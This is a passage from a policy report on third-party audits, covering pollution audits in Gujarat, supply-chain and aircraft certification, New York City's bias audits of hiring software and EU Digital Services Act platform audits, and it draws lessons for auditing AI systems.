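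The certificate's content may explain this. An earlier draft of the emissions paper, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013), points out that the auditors check whether a firm has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. They do not check emissions against a limit, so a plant with excellent procedures could pass while polluting heavily. Yet the draft also cites two careful comparisons in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard of the same kind, cut pollution more than others. Certifying procedures may therefore help in some settings, even though it did not make Responsible Care effective.

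The programme still exists. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The report gives no figures for non-members, so readers cannot tell whether the programme caused the reduction.

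### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its most polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports.

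In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants that appeared to need such an audit in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to the new rules for two years. Most of the plants were textile factories.

| | Normal arrangement | New arrangement |
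|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Set in advance at 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |

The old fee was often too low to cover a proper audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that one cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, so many auditors could hardly have taken all the measurements they reported. For the repeat measurements, staff from engineering colleges went to the same place in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants. Near the end of the experiment, they did the same at a sample of plants under the normal arrangement so the researchers could compare the two groups.

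Under the normal arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did in the repeat measurements. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new arrangement cut false reports of this kind by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the client did not choose or pay them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

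About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary between plants.) A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

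The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. The plants evidently expected the regulator to act on accurate reports.

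Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the payments mattered, but they had not randomised when the payments began. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work.

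The Gujarat reform reduced the financial incentive to hide a fault, which the earlier hypothetical example illustrated. An auditor no longer lost a client by reporting pollution, and repeat measurements made a false report more likely to be discovered.

### What factory auditors report

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, block fire exits or underpay staff. These audits can fail. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

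Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, which controls for lasting differences between factories. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

| Circumstance of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
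|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team included both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more training courses | About one more violation |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each additional year added less. Postgraduate degrees and unannounced visits made no significant difference.

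The effect of payment is much smaller than one might expect from Gujarat. But the brand usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid generally had less power over the auditor than a plant in Gujarat did. The power to choose the auditor may do more damage than the payment, though neither study tested this directly.

Short and colleagues had no repeat measurements, so they could not tell which reports were accurate, and they treated a longer list of violations as a sign of a better audit. That is reasonable on average, but a returning auditor might report fewer problems partly because the factory had fixed some of them. The study therefore controlled for how many audits each factory had already had. Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors, which is cheap and does not change who pays.

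### Boeing's delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf.

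Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. He also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

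In their final report of September 2020, the majority staff of the House transportation committee described a simulator test from years before the crashes. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of these representatives said they perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also had a financial reason to downplay the software, since it had promised one airline a million dollars per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

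Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. The two views are compatible because delegation can work for familiar parts but fail for a novel system that the regulator does not understand, especially when the people who do understand it work for the manufacturer.

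Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and it must review the assumptions about how pilots will react to a critical new feature before it delegates that feature's certification. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the law penalises managers who interfere with the FAA's representatives. The FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. It returned part of that task to the company in September 2025.

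### The certifier that did not look at the silicone

The EU requires an outside assessment of breast implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), but for years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world.

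TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the implants or the company's business records. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was also a victim.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed what PIP was buying. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court also said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines whether patients can claim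 damages.

Schmitt lost in Germany that June, because the courts found nothing that should have made the certifier suspicious. In France, after several contradictory rulings, the Paris Court of Appeal ruled in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The 2017 ruling left a gap, since a certifier that checks very little is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to check further. EU legislators largely closed this gap for medical devices that same year by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. The AI Act provides for periodic audits by notified bodies and allows extra tests, but does not require unannounced visits.

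### How far the results apply to AI

Responsible Care resembles a voluntary AI code quite closely. Outsiders could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one, and no member had ever been expelled. But King and Lenox could study it only because the law made plants report their emissions, and they warned that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of these industries, because nobody collects figures on wrongly rejected job applicants, so no researcher could now compare the firms that use ALTAI with those that don't. The certificate's failure is also a warning about AI audits that examine only a company's procedures. A hiring firm could document its testing process well and still sell a tool that treats women unfairly.

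The Boeing case applies most directly to frontier AI, where the companies employ many of the people who understand the newest systems. A government that relied on the companies' assessments would need enough experts of its own to notice when a feature was new and dangerous. It would also start from a weaker position than the FAA, which could ground the aircraft.

PIP's fraud would be easier with software, because a company can show an auditor one version of a model and give customers another without having to hide any physical materials. Even an honest company changes its systems often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor of AI systems would therefore need a way to confirm that the system it tested is the one in use, and to repeat the test after important changes.

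The research on factory audits probably applies well to AI in one respect. Whether a supplier mistreats its workers is partly a matter of judgement, as are many questions about AI. Short and colleagues found that auditors' training, and whether they had audited the factory before, affected what they reported. The effects may differ considerably in size for AI audits.

Gujarat offers the best evidence that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can make audits more honest. But its auditors had a legal limit to check against, 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air, and an agreed way to measure it. A second team could return ten days later and show that the first had invented its figures. A second auditor could also repeat the test of the hiring tool described earlier, but there is no agreed limit for the gap between men and women. Other harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely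 teenager, don't even have an agreed test.

Assigning auditors at random is also harder with a handful of frontier developers and few qualified auditors than with 473 plants and dozens of audit firms. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, but an AI company that volunteers for an audit may face no penalty when the auditor accurately reports a fault.

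## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, forbids employers to use certain software to choose staff unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. On paper, these employers cannot refuse an outside audit, just as the most polluting plants in Gujarat could not. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law is therefore an early test of whether legally requiring outside audits is enough.

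The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. It held a public hearing on each of two drafts of the detailed rules before issuing its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, six months after the law took effect.

### Who needs an audit

The law applies to employers and employment agencies, including when they fill remote jobs that report to an office in the city. It does not apply to the vendors that build most of the software, because many are based outside the city's jurisdiction.

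An employer needs an audit only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, an employer that bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score and 30% on each of two other criteria needs an audit, but an employer that gives the same tool's score 30% and an interview 40% doesn't.

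The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the result. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that failed badly in Gujarat.

The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on the jobs section of its website. It must also notify candidates that it uses a tool and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree.

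Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, the top daily fine for 365 days. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the real maximum is unclear. The law also gives rejected applicants no right to sue over a missing audit.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who get through. The audit then reports an impact ratio for each group:

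impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 60 men and 40 women. The men's impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67.

American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and a reason to investigate. The hiring firm in the earlier sections would have a ratio of 0.6 (12% ÷ 20%), which a New York auditor would have to calculate.

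Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, though, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67, or 0.1, and keep using the tool. Laws against discrimination still apply, but the city's Commission on Human Rights and, for federal law, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforce them, not DCWP.

Many tools give applicants a score instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so both ratios are 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

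The audit also leaves out several other things.

| Left out of the required audit | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Age, disability and pregnancy | The audit covers only sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. |
| Small groups | The auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. |
| The employer's own cut-off and applicants | The auditor may pool data from several employers, so an audit may contain very little about the employer that posts it. |
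| The rest of the hiring process | Nobody reports how recruiters treat the applicants whom the tool puts forward, or how fair the human alternative is. |
| Whether the tool predicts good work | A tool that chose people by lottery would have ratios close to 1. |

The last omission matters because a screening test's legality under American civil rights law can depend on whether it measures what the job requires, as former EEOC chair Burrows explains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026).

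### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits, because the city keeps no central collection of them. By early November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and several audits lacked it for more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* further applicants did not state their group, then the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

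*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected all of them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If they were all women and the tool selected all of them, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

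By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The method relies on an extreme assumption, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even that is a lot of uncertainty for a document that some employers and vendors present as proof of fairness.

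The rules allow employers with too little real data to use "test data", and 16% of the reports did. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results could not show how the tool treats anyone. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. These practices look a lot like audit washing, though most reports used real data.

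### The missing audits

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers for corrections.

| | Employers checked | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
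| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study does not show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software at all, or may give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers may email notices after someone applies, and the students did not apply.

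Outsiders cannot count a missing audit as a breach of the law, because they do not know whether the employer needed one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but not those that should and don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and they may have been right. Providers can also claim an exemption under the EU AI Act, but they must register that claim, whereas a New York employer does not have to tell anyone.

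The sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. Gerchick and colleagues later searched more widely but found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

### What auditors told researchers

For a companion to the Cornell study, Groves and colleagues interviewed people who carry out these audits. Gerchick and colleagues report that the auditors often struggled to get the data they felt they needed. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally see the vendor's training data or how the software works. The auditors also worried that the law's vagueness would let dishonest firms pick the most flattering data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to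 the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Several auditors said clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Some also said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. That fits poorly with the published results in the Cornell study, where only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The later study's figure of 53% is less contradictory than it seems, because it counts any audit with at least one low ratio, and one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers publish good results and hide bad ones, but they cannot prove it. They know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios before their study began, but it did not answer their questions and may simply have stopped using the tool.

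An employer has a fairly good reason to hide a bad audit. A published ratio of 0.67 can be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, and Local Law 144 gives employers no protection for publishing it. Wright and colleagues argue that a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines. The federal settlement they cite is fairly weak support, since it was for $365,000, less than the theoretical maximum fine. But the comparison also depends on how likely each penalty is, and in the law's first years an employer that published nothing had little reason to expect a fine.

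Auditors in New York give their report to the client, who decides whether anyone else sees it, whereas auditors in Gujarat had to send theirs to the regulator. A bad result in New York may therefore stay private even if the auditor is honest.

### The Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

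DCWP had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.) Companies might have had an answer to some of the potential violations. Still, DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so its single finding is weak evidence of how well the companies complied.

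The 32 companies came from lists of employers with audits published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The sample therefore excluded employers that had published nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, with questions about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

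The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence when the law makes such evidence hard to get. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to route complaints properly, examine audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found.

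Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement. The department blamed a lack of resources for its reliance on complaints, which supports the Comptroller's conclusion.

### Changes in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the budget and staff of the department, which now also has a research and analytics division. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became its commissioner in early 2026. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing city laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list their automated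 hiring tools. The forecast comes from a law firm that sells compliance advice, but a regulator with analysts could at least repeat the Comptroller's exercise on a larger scale.

Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it. The New York law depends partly on this protection, because it sets no limit for the ratio and relies on the threat of discrimination cases to make employers act on a low one. If the threat of federal cases fades, employers may be less afraid to publish a low ratio, but they will also have less reason to fix the tool. Private lawsuits remain possible.

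### Competing explanations

Wright and colleagues mainly blame the definition of a covered tool, which lets employers decide that the law does not apply to them. They propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would end the odd situation where the same software needs an audit at one company but not at another. The city could also treat a missing audit as a breach once it knew that an employer used such a tool. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had helped shape the current narrow definition.

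The Comptroller's findings point to a problem with enforcement. DCWP found one problem where others found 17, and employers' discretion cannot explain the difference because those companies had already published audits. Complaints are also poorly suited to enforcing this law, because even an applicant who knows that an employer used software cannot see how much weight the employer gave the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, so that the regulator would not have to wait for a complaint.

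A more sceptical view is that compulsory audits are themselves the problem, because companies will buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law and then advertise it. The audits based on random scores support this view, and so does one audit firm's experience of building software to automate the audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reports shortcomings in the law's data requirements, its coverage of demographic groups and its metrics. But these are mostly faults in what the city required of auditors, and it could require more. Making the audits voluntary would hardly help, since an employer with a bad result would have even less reason to publish it.

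A pass mark would give the results consequences, but Wright and colleagues, who suggest one, admit that any limit would be "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". Auditors could also choose data that let a tool pass, which some researchers call "discrimination-hacking". To catch this, the city would need someone to repeat a sample of the audits, as researchers did in Gujarat.

New York City has not really tested compulsory audits, because an employer could avoid one by describing its hiring process as outside the law's scope, and the city rarely checked. The law did have some effect, as one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city while still using them elsewhere. It is unknown whether its applicants are better off, because human recruiters can discriminate too, and no law requires employers to publish their recruiters' impact ratios.

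## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU

Unlike New York's law, the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, makes clear who needs an audit. The European Commission decides which services need a yearly audit and publishes the list. A service qualifies if 45 million people, about 10% of the EU's population, use it every month. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit by December 2025, and anyone could tell from the list that their reports were missing.

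The audits are also much broader than New York's. They cover how a service handles reports of illegal content, labels advertisements and protects minors, and what it tells users about its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or products people see. Each service must also assess the "systemic risks" it creates, for example to fundamental rights, public debate and public health, and take steps to reduce them. The auditor then checks that assessment, so the Act requires both self-assessment and an outside audit.

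### The rules for auditors and platforms

Article 37 of the Act requires each designated service to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds the detailed procedure. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) explains how the two laws fit together.

An auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, documents, algorithms, test environments and premises, and make its staff available. Under the rules, this is far better access than most auditors of hiring software get in New York. But the platform still chooses its auditor and can replace it, as the plants in Gujarat could when their auditors were reporting false readings.

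For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must be highly, though not absolutely, certain of it. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion, it must explain why.

Unless the overall opinion is positive, the auditor also makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to answer them in an "audit implementation report". The platform may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and propose another way to comply. It must publish the audit within three months, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

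### Three rounds of reports

Nineteen services published the first audit reports in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of these audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025). The consultancy FTI audited X, formerly Twitter, and a smaller specialist firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. Its percentages for individual duties exclude cases where the auditor reached no conclusion.

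| | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's earlier *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 first-round reports as negative, rather than 16. By either count, the overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a platform complies. Suppose a platform has 60 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion. It avoids a negative overall opinion only if none of the 60 conclusions is negative, which has a probability of 0.94 to the power of 60, or about 2%. In practice failures cluster on certain platforms, but a platform that sends some notices late can still get the same overall opinion as one that ignores half its duties.

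The conclusions on single duties are more informative. These are from the second round.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep minors safe | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |

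Auditors judged platforms most harshly on notices, where they can count how many were sent and how quickly. They seldom failed a platform on systemic risk, where the law is vaguest.

The third round is still coming out, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that some documents had not been published by 1 December. They report that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI's rejection of that reasoning shows that an auditor can rule against a client that pays it, though the ruling has not yet changed Pornhub's policy.

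In the first round, Wikipedia met all 77 duties that applied to it and was the only service with a clean report. A year later it had the highest share of negative conclusions, although its auditor was still Holistic AI. Wikipedia may have become worse at complying, or Holistic AI may have become stricter, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

### Whose definition of "promptly"?

The Act uses many words, such as "promptly" and "frequently", that must be defined before anyone can test them. The delegated regulation supplies few definitions and lets auditors take the platform's own benchmarks into account. Zornetta quotes a warning from the Mozilla Foundation that companies could in effect provide the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". During the consultation on the regulation, large audit firms also warned that leaving the criteria to auditors would make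 reports hard to compare and could undermine the auditors' independence.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that EY's contract to audit Facebook ruled out opinions on legal interpretation and made Facebook responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Facebook defined "timely" complaint handling as within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as seven infringements in a year, which would lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

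This approach can miss a failing that users would notice. The Act entitles them to a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram offered one but did not keep it switched on, and EY did not treat this as a problem in its audit. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on whether influencers can label paid posts. All eight had passed, but their auditors had interpreted the duty in different ways.

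The gap is widest for recommender systems. In its audit of YouTube, EY checked that the main parameters in the code matched YouTube's public description. But it said it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports. An auditor can therefore confirm that YouTube describes its algorithm accurately without judging whether the algorithm leads teenagers to harmful videos. For systemic risks, the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented procedure, much as the auditors of Responsible Care had certified chemical firms' management systems.

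Zornetta mainly blames the regulation for the missing criteria, while Holznagel blames the auditors, arguing that a firm hired to assess compliance with a law has to interpret it. He adds that some disagreement between auditors is healthy, as it is between lower courts. He is right that measuring Facebook against its own definitions is not really an audit against the Act. But an auditor that adopts a strict interpretation on its own risks losing the client, so it would be safer for the Commission to set the criteria. The Commission has begun to do this with its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with them.

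### Duties under investigation

Auditors also declined to judge compliance with some duties because the Commission was already investigating it. In the first round, EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. In both cases, these included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect minors and give researchers access to data.

The auditors argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen, so they could not be certain enough to reach a conclusion. Their industry group, the European Contact Group, recommends this approach. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a duty for this reason, and that EY itself reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Because the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a breach,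 the practice tends to remove the outside audit from the duties a platform is suspected of breaching.

### X, its two auditors and the Commission

X is a useful test because one of its auditors judged duties that were under investigation, another did not, and the Commission has since ruled on some of those duties. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and sent X preliminary findings in July 2024, according to European Interest's *Digital Services Act*.

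FTI completed its audit that August and was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, advertising and content moderation affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had treated this only as a way to reduce risk, and FTI expected it to consider whether the policy also created risks.

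X refused to carry out these recommendations, arguing that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. For the next audit it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) reached no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including those on which FTI had failed X. BDO gave a negative overall opinion but wrote that, without these ten gaps, the result would have been "positive with comments".

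In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros (EU Reporter, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). All three breaches concerned duties that BDO had not judged.

| Duty | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not deceive users through design | No conclusion | Breach. Anyone could buy a "verified" blue checkmark without X meaningfully checking who they were. |
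| Keep a public archive of advertisements | No conclusion | Breach. The archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. |
| Give researchers access to public data | No conclusion | Breach. X failed to provide the access. |

FTI had found X compliant with the last of these duties after reviewing its internal processes, although the Commission had already accused X of breaching it in its preliminary findings. In the regulator's view, then, FTI was wrong on this point. The more cautious auditor had given no opinion on it. FTI's criticisms of X's risk assessment may prove better founded, but in December 2025 the Commission had not yet ruled on that part of the case.

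BDO's report is also weak on 14 duties for which X had reported no occasion on which they applied. For these, BDO examined only the design of X's procedures. One of them is the duty to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. It is surprising that a platform of X's size reported no such case in ten months. X may have removed these users under its own rules instead, but BDO could have tested this by sampling repeat offenders.

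X could reject FTI's recommendations if it wrote down its reasons. The Commission gave X 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to produce a plan for the other two breaches, according to Slaughter and May's *X fined €120m for breaches of EU Digital Services Act*.

Outsiders checking an audit see only part of the evidence, since platforms may redact sensitive passages before publication. The public version of FTI's audit of X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), omits the auditors' names. FTI also declined to attach proof of its qualifications because the report might circulate freely. According to Albert, auditors generally describe their methods and evidence too vaguely for readers to follow.

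### Whether the audits changed anything

The best defence of the audits is that they found real faults without relying on whistleblowers, including at companies that were paying for them. Deloitte recalculated figures in the transparency report of Zalando, an online clothes shop, and got different numbers. It also found that Booking.com met only 33 of 80 duties and failed 17, and that there was too little evidence to judge the other 30. FTI noticed that X seemed to treat accounts with large followings or "verified" status differently from those of ordinary users.

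Some platforms also seem to have fixed faults after an audit. Between the two rounds, negative conclusions on explaining to users why the platform restricted their content fell from 26% to 5%, and those on the transparency of recommender systems fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the provision, to zero. Google (2025) published an audit with a separate category for failings the company had corrected during the audit period or in line with its implementation report, so at least some repairs followed directly from a recommendation.

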